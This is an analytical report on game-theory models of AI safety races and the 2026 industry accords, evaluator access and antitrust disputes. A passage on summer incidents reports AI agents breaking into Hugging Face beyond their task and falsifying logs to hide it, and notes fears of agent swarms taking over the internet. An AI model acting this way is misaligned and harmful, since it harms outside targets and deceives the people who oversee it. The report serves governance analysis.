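Signatories skip safety whenever their rival refuses to sign, so a refuser never gets to exploit a safe developer, and both earn what two unsafe developers earn. When two honest signatories meet, they earn what two safe developers earn, minus a small cost of committing. Copying therefore favours signatories over open refusers almost exactly when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which in the main example happens when the risk is above about a third.

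Punishment is still needed to deal with cheats. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 units and the cheat by 1, honest signatories can compete with cheats at any risk. If it slows both by 1 unit, they can do so only above a risk of about 0.6. In the calculations, open refusers are most common at low risk, punishing signatories at intermediate risk and safe outsiders at high risk. An outside institution that slows down cheats produces similar results.

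Voluntary commitments do better than general punishment mainly when nobody knows the risk. A regulator who knew that the race was in the dilemma zone could punish all unsafe developers without over-regulating. Without that knowledge, the regulator can leave the decision to the developers, who will sign a commitment if safety benefits them more.

The scheme's weakness is that nobody punishes developers who openly refuse to sign. If a disaster would mostly harm other people, developers may refuse even though society would want them to be safe. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to later work. If an agreement among six developers needed every signature, and each signed independently with a probability of 90 per cent, it would take effect only about half the time.

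Other models also treat regulators and users as decision-makers. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators decide whether to enforce the rules, developers decide whether to comply, and users decide whether to trust the product, which may depend on the regulators' reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers or watch the regulators, a role close to an auditor's. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users choose how closely to monitor AI companies over repeated interactions, and companies can shift more risk onto users who check too little. These models concern safe products and justified trust, so they are only indirectly relevant to a disaster that strikes all developers together.

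### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar race. It lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. Skipping safety moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and raised her chance of a setback if she won or tied. That chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent for a player who always skipped safety.

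Players did not act more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to skip safety after their rival had skipped it, and tended to skip it more when they were behind. These last findings come from exploratory analyses of 338 participants, so they need further testing. An evolutionary model with conditional strategies reproduces the broad pattern, but fits best with weak selection and frequent exploration, which means a lot of noise. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and reports that leading language models follow more extreme policies than people do.

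### How the race differs from a collective-risk dilemma

The table shows what a player gains by contributing or being safe, depending on how many of the other five do the same. The first row repeats the earlier example of a collective-risk dilemma. The other rows apply Han and colleagues' race to six developers, with a prize worth 100 units per round of safe work. They leave out the small market income.

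| Others who contribute or are safe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma, threshold of 3, r = 0.5 | −10 | −10 | +40 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Race, r = 0.6 | −10 | −12 | −15 | −20 | −30 | −43 |
| Race, r = 0.95 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −4 | +9 |

The race has no contribution threshold that averts disaster. It resembles a dilemma in which all six members must contribute, because safe developers share the prize only if everyone is safe. In that dilemma, however, a member whose partners all contribute does better by contributing too once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. The prize in the race is easier to take when the other developers are safe, so staying safe is the better choice only when the risk exceeds 89 per cent.

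The basic race also differs from a collective-risk dilemma in that only unsafe developers lose when disaster strikes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the risks of AI development as more individual than those of climate change. This assumption fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe that harms everybody.

Han and colleagues tested a shared disaster, in which a safe developer loses some or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival fails. Sharing the disaster made almost no difference when the prize was near. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns only 0.6 units a round, so it has hardly anything to lose, whereas players in a collective-risk dilemma can lose an endowment they already own.

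Adding an endowment changes the answer. Suppose each developer owns E before the race and an unsafe winner exposes everyone to a risk r of losing everything. Leaving aside the value of finishing early, a developer whose only rival is safe does better by staying safe if

E > B(1/(2r) − 1)

At a risk of 10 per cent, E must be more than four times the prize. With six developers, it must be more than seven times.

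*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that both developers race however bad the catastrophe would be, because it would hit winner and loser alike and so does not affect the comparison between winning and losing. This follows if a rival will deploy the dangerous system anyway, since one developer's restraint would not prevent the catastrophe, but not if developers can avert it by all holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

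These differences limit what carries over from the earlier models. Results that depend on a player being pivotal for a threshold, such as the coexistence of contributors and free-riders, have no counterpart in Han and colleagues' race. Fines could still work, but they would have to outweigh a share of the prize as well as the cost of safety. The rule of rewarding first and punishing later also carries over if developers imitate one another and the institution spends a fixed budget on rewards or fines, because the point at which it switches does not depend on the game. But the rule could over-regulate when risk is low. Agreements that take effect only when everyone signs carry over best, because they protect safe developers from a rival that refuses.

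### A safety threshold shared by two firms

The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to a collective-risk dilemma. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm is above this level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

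The disaster is therefore shared, and there is a threshold, though it is a level of technology rather than a number of contributors. One racing firm is enough to cross it, so avoiding all risk requires restraint from both. There is a private prize too. A firm's profit grows at a rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. (β here has nothing to do with the intensity of selection.)

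Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the leader may wait for its rival and both then advance only as fast as safety research does. They summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would leave the value of racing from the threshold unchanged.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms at the threshold cannot sustain pacing |
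| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit when both firms race, and the upper limit is the extra growth when only one does. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns 0.340 instead of 0.345 (relative to its initial profit). As in a collective-risk dilemma, the good outcome is stable, but neither firm can reach it alone.

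Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the formula allows a delay of up to 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6.

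These results hold only if firms reason about the future. Until disaster strikes, a firm that races earns more than a rival that paces, and both lose everything when it does. If each firm instead copied whichever was earning more, both would race however high the hazard, just as payoff imitation always favours defection when one group contains the whole population.

The model also assumes that firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies, so it leaves out the uncertainty that undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. The threshold's exact position might matter less if the hazard rose gradually instead of jumping sharply at that point.

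## The AI developers' agreements of 2026 compared with the models

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several competing AI companies said publicly that their industry should slow down, and six companies signed an accord on safety. Their situation is close to a collective-risk dilemma, because each company bears the cost of its own caution while a disaster could harm all of them.

### From a weakened pledge to a joint accord

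In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

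In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

That summer also brought the first widely reported attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own.

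Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

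- Every leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also backed the essay, but Outlook India reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

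On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop new models.

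Within five weeks, Anthropic had kept at least part of its promise about evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and some details of its models.

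Development did not appear to be slowing. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This does not show that Amodei broke a promise, because most of that year came before his essay and Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators, not to slowing down.

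Later in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the overall pace. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Meanwhile, the United States and China both announced, after a summit in September, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has promised to slow AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange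 best practices for testing advanced models before release.

### How the case fits the model

The table matches the parts of the basic model with their closest counterparts among AI developers.

| | Basic model | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Groups of six from a larger population | Six signatories, plus others in the US, China and elsewhere |
| Contribution | A fixed payment | Slowing down, or accepting audits and evaluators |
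| Contributors needed | Three of six | Possibly every developer able to cause the disaster |
| Who bears the loss | The members of the failed group | All developers and everybody else |
| Cost of contributing | A tenth of the endowment | Modest for audits, potentially very large for slowing down alone |
| Gain from defecting | The cost saved | The cost saved, plus business taken from slower rivals |
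| Rewards and penalties | None, unless an institution adds them | Reputation, some fines and audit laws, and lawsuits against coordination |
| How players decide | They copy those who earn more | They plan, and watch their rivals |

The number of players depends on who could cause a disaster soon. Nvidia signed the accord but mainly supplies chips to the others, while Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the relevant group may have only two members for a while. It will grow as other developers reach the same capabilities, which will happen sooner if the leaders slow down.

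It is also unclear what counts as a contribution. Audits can help a company notice that a model is dangerous, and they let rivals check whether they are keeping their promises to each other. But audits avert a disaster only if the company then holds the model back or fixes it, which is the expensive part.

### The price of slowing down alone

In the basic model, contributing costs the same whatever the others do, but the cost of slowing down AI development depends on whether rivals slow down too. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage, whereas a company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals.

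A made-up example shows what this changes. Suppose each developer is worth 100 units. If all developers slow down, each gives up 5 units. A developer that slows down while another races loses 30, and one that races while all the others slow down gains 30. If any developer races, there is a 50% chance that they all lose everything. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| | All the others slow down | At least one other races |
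|---|---|---|
| She slows down | 95 | 35 |
| She races | 65 | 50 |

The head of one of the companies does better by slowing down if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all her rivals will do the same. With five rivals that decide independently, she must be 80 per cent confident that each will slow down, compared with 33 per cent for a single rival.

The prize can also remove the good outcome altogether, because if the risk of disaster is below about 27 per cent, the head of a company in this example does better by racing even when everyone else slows down. Karpf (2026) gives some idea of what the companies think is at stake, reporting in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. An addressable market is the most that all sellers together might earn, so the figure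 greatly exaggerates any one company's prize, but even a modest share of it would make restraint expensive.

A conditional agreement would help a great deal. The companies would slow down only if all of them signed, and would otherwise race. A company would then gain no advantage by refusing, because its refusal would free the others to race too. Signing would be in its interest whenever the risk exceeded 5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent without the condition. The same mechanism protects honest signatories in Han and colleagues' model of the race.

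The contract works only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping to it. At a risk of 10 per cent, a company that secretly raced while the others slowed down would expect 117 units instead of 95. Embedded evaluators could therefore matter more for verification than for their direct effect on safety, and Amodei describes them that way.

The September promises only partly resemble such a contract. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI matched the promise, also unconditionally. Neither made a comparable promise about pace. In its February policy, which is conditional, Anthropic specified only when it would not pause and offered rivals nothing in return for slowing down.

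American law makes the missing contract harder to write. Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down, which the subscribers say would make the services they pay for less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. In the models' terms, the suit is a possible fine for coordinating, and each player remains free to contribute alone but would have to give up much more to do so.

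Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Crowell & Moring point out that the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise the same legal concern.

### Incidents, warnings and an unknown threshold

Players who learn only from losses cannot respond in time to a single global catastrophe, but visible incidents give companies evidence about a disaster that has not happened yet. The Hugging Face attack changed Amodei's view of the risk, and he urged every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them.

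People respond differently to higher perceived risk. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development. Someone who believes a rival will race anyway can take the danger seriously and still conclude that their own side must win the race.

The incidents also did the developers very little harm, since the agents' targets were outsiders and the economic damage was minimal. In Milinski and Innocenti's experiment, small interim losses that struck every player did not help groups reach the final target. Incidents that mainly harm other people give a developer even less reason to change, unless customers, courts or governments penalize it.

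Nobody knows how capable a system must be before it can cause a catastrophe. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a personal estimate about one kind of attack. When the danger point is unknown, a company can hope that its next model will still fall below it, as players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments hoped that the group would need fewer contributions. An uncertain deadline can encourage early action, but the companies would first have to agree on how much action is enough.

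### Small groups and local rules

The finding that small groups cooperate more easily applies to AI developers in one respect. When all of them must hold back, each developer needs less confidence in the others if there are few of them, as the example with two and six companies shows. This holds only if the companies plan ahead, because payoff imitation never favours restraint when one group contains the whole population.

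The related advice to divide a large negotiation into smaller groups fails because Anthropic and OpenAI could reach an agreement between themselves and still suffer a disaster caused by somebody else. Their agreement might buy time, since the others would need to catch up first. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation.

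Local institutions also lose most of their advantage when the risk comes from AI. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' model, they protect groups that each face a separate disaster, whereas an AI catastrophe would also affect the country that regulates best.

The European Union has the strongest fines. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Sales outside Europe therefore count towards the maximum fine, but the rules apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer that sells nothing there faces little risk of a fine.

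The fine is also small compared with the prize in a race. In Han and colleagues' model of a race between six developers, a developer whose rivals all stay safe does better by staying safe too only if the risk is above 88.9 per cent. A fine of 3 per cent of the winner's whole prize, even if it were certain to be imposed, would lower that figure only to 88.5 per cent. Fines of this size may well persuade a company to carry out an audit or publish a report, because those cost far less than losing the race.

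Crowell & Moring describes a wave of US state laws that require transparency plans and incident reports, and an Illinois law that requires safety audits. An audit law in one state does not affect developers elsewhere, and an audit does not by itself make a company slow down.

Local rules could still be a starting point for wider ones. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many principles from the accord and from state laws. Building wider rules from local ones would resemble the models' result that institutions are easier to start locally, but a legislature copying another's rule is a different process from players copying richer players. Whether it leads to effective sanctions is untested.

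### Rewards and shared funding

Nobody has tried the rule of rewarding first and punishing later. No government or fund pays developers to slow down, and any such payment would have to compete with what they expect to earn by racing.

The closest thing to a reward is the advantage careful companies may have in recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". It is a real example of payoff imitation, and it could spread safety practices that cost less than the talent they attract is worth. The recruiting advantage probably would not offset the profit lost by long delaying the release of a profitable model.

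Góis and colleagues' reasoning suggests that penalties would eventually matter for AI developers too. A policy that offers only rewards from a fixed budget is weakest when all but one participant cooperate, and a single AI developer that refuses could be enough to cause the disaster.

Quorum funding is also untested, because the accord creates no shared fund or common enforcer. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method either, so each company arranges its own assessment.

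The evaluators at Anthropic resemble a local institution with a quorum of one, but they watch only the company that admits them. They can publish criticism, which may damage its reputation, but they cannot fine it. A company that admits evaluators therefore risks a penalty that a more secretive rival avoids. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' model, by contrast, the funders' fines fall on defectors.

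Relying on a developer's permission also creates a conflict of interest. CNA reports concerns among researchers that the leading companies could influence independent reviews by restricting publication or access to sensitive information. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. A fund with many contributors and an evaluator that none of them can dismiss would reduce this dependence, but nobody has set up such an arrangement.

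### Pledges and the two readings of the accord

Pledges hold up best when the promised actions require little sacrifice and are easy to check. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators within hours of Anthropic's promise, and Anthropic then gave METR access. Pledges to slow down, which would be a greater sacrifice, remain untested because the companies have supported the idea without saying how much each would slow down or for how long.

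One can read the accord as a first step in coordination. It gives the six competitors a shared description of responsible practice and a reason to meet regularly, and it commits all of them to outside assessment, which some had not promised in September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations as the technology evolves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, free pledges appeared to help groups coordinate, and they may also help companies that are unsure what their rivals will do.

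The accord can also look like a pledge without penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Many developers already had internal safety teams, so part of the accord commits them to what they were already doing. Del Ponte and colleagues found the same weakness in the laboratory, where players who chose their own limits mostly kept their pledges but did not reduce their output.

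The second reading fits the text better. The accord sets no pace or penalty, and each signatory can decide how strict its own controls should be, whereas players in the pledge experiments named an amount. Anthropic had promised its arrangement with METR more than two weeks before the accord, so that arrangement is not evidence against this reading.

The first reading would gain support if published audits led a company to delay a model, or if a law applied the same requirements to developers who had not signed. In October, the administration gave a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Even a working incident channel with China requires further steps. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree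 on which ones are serious enough to pass on.
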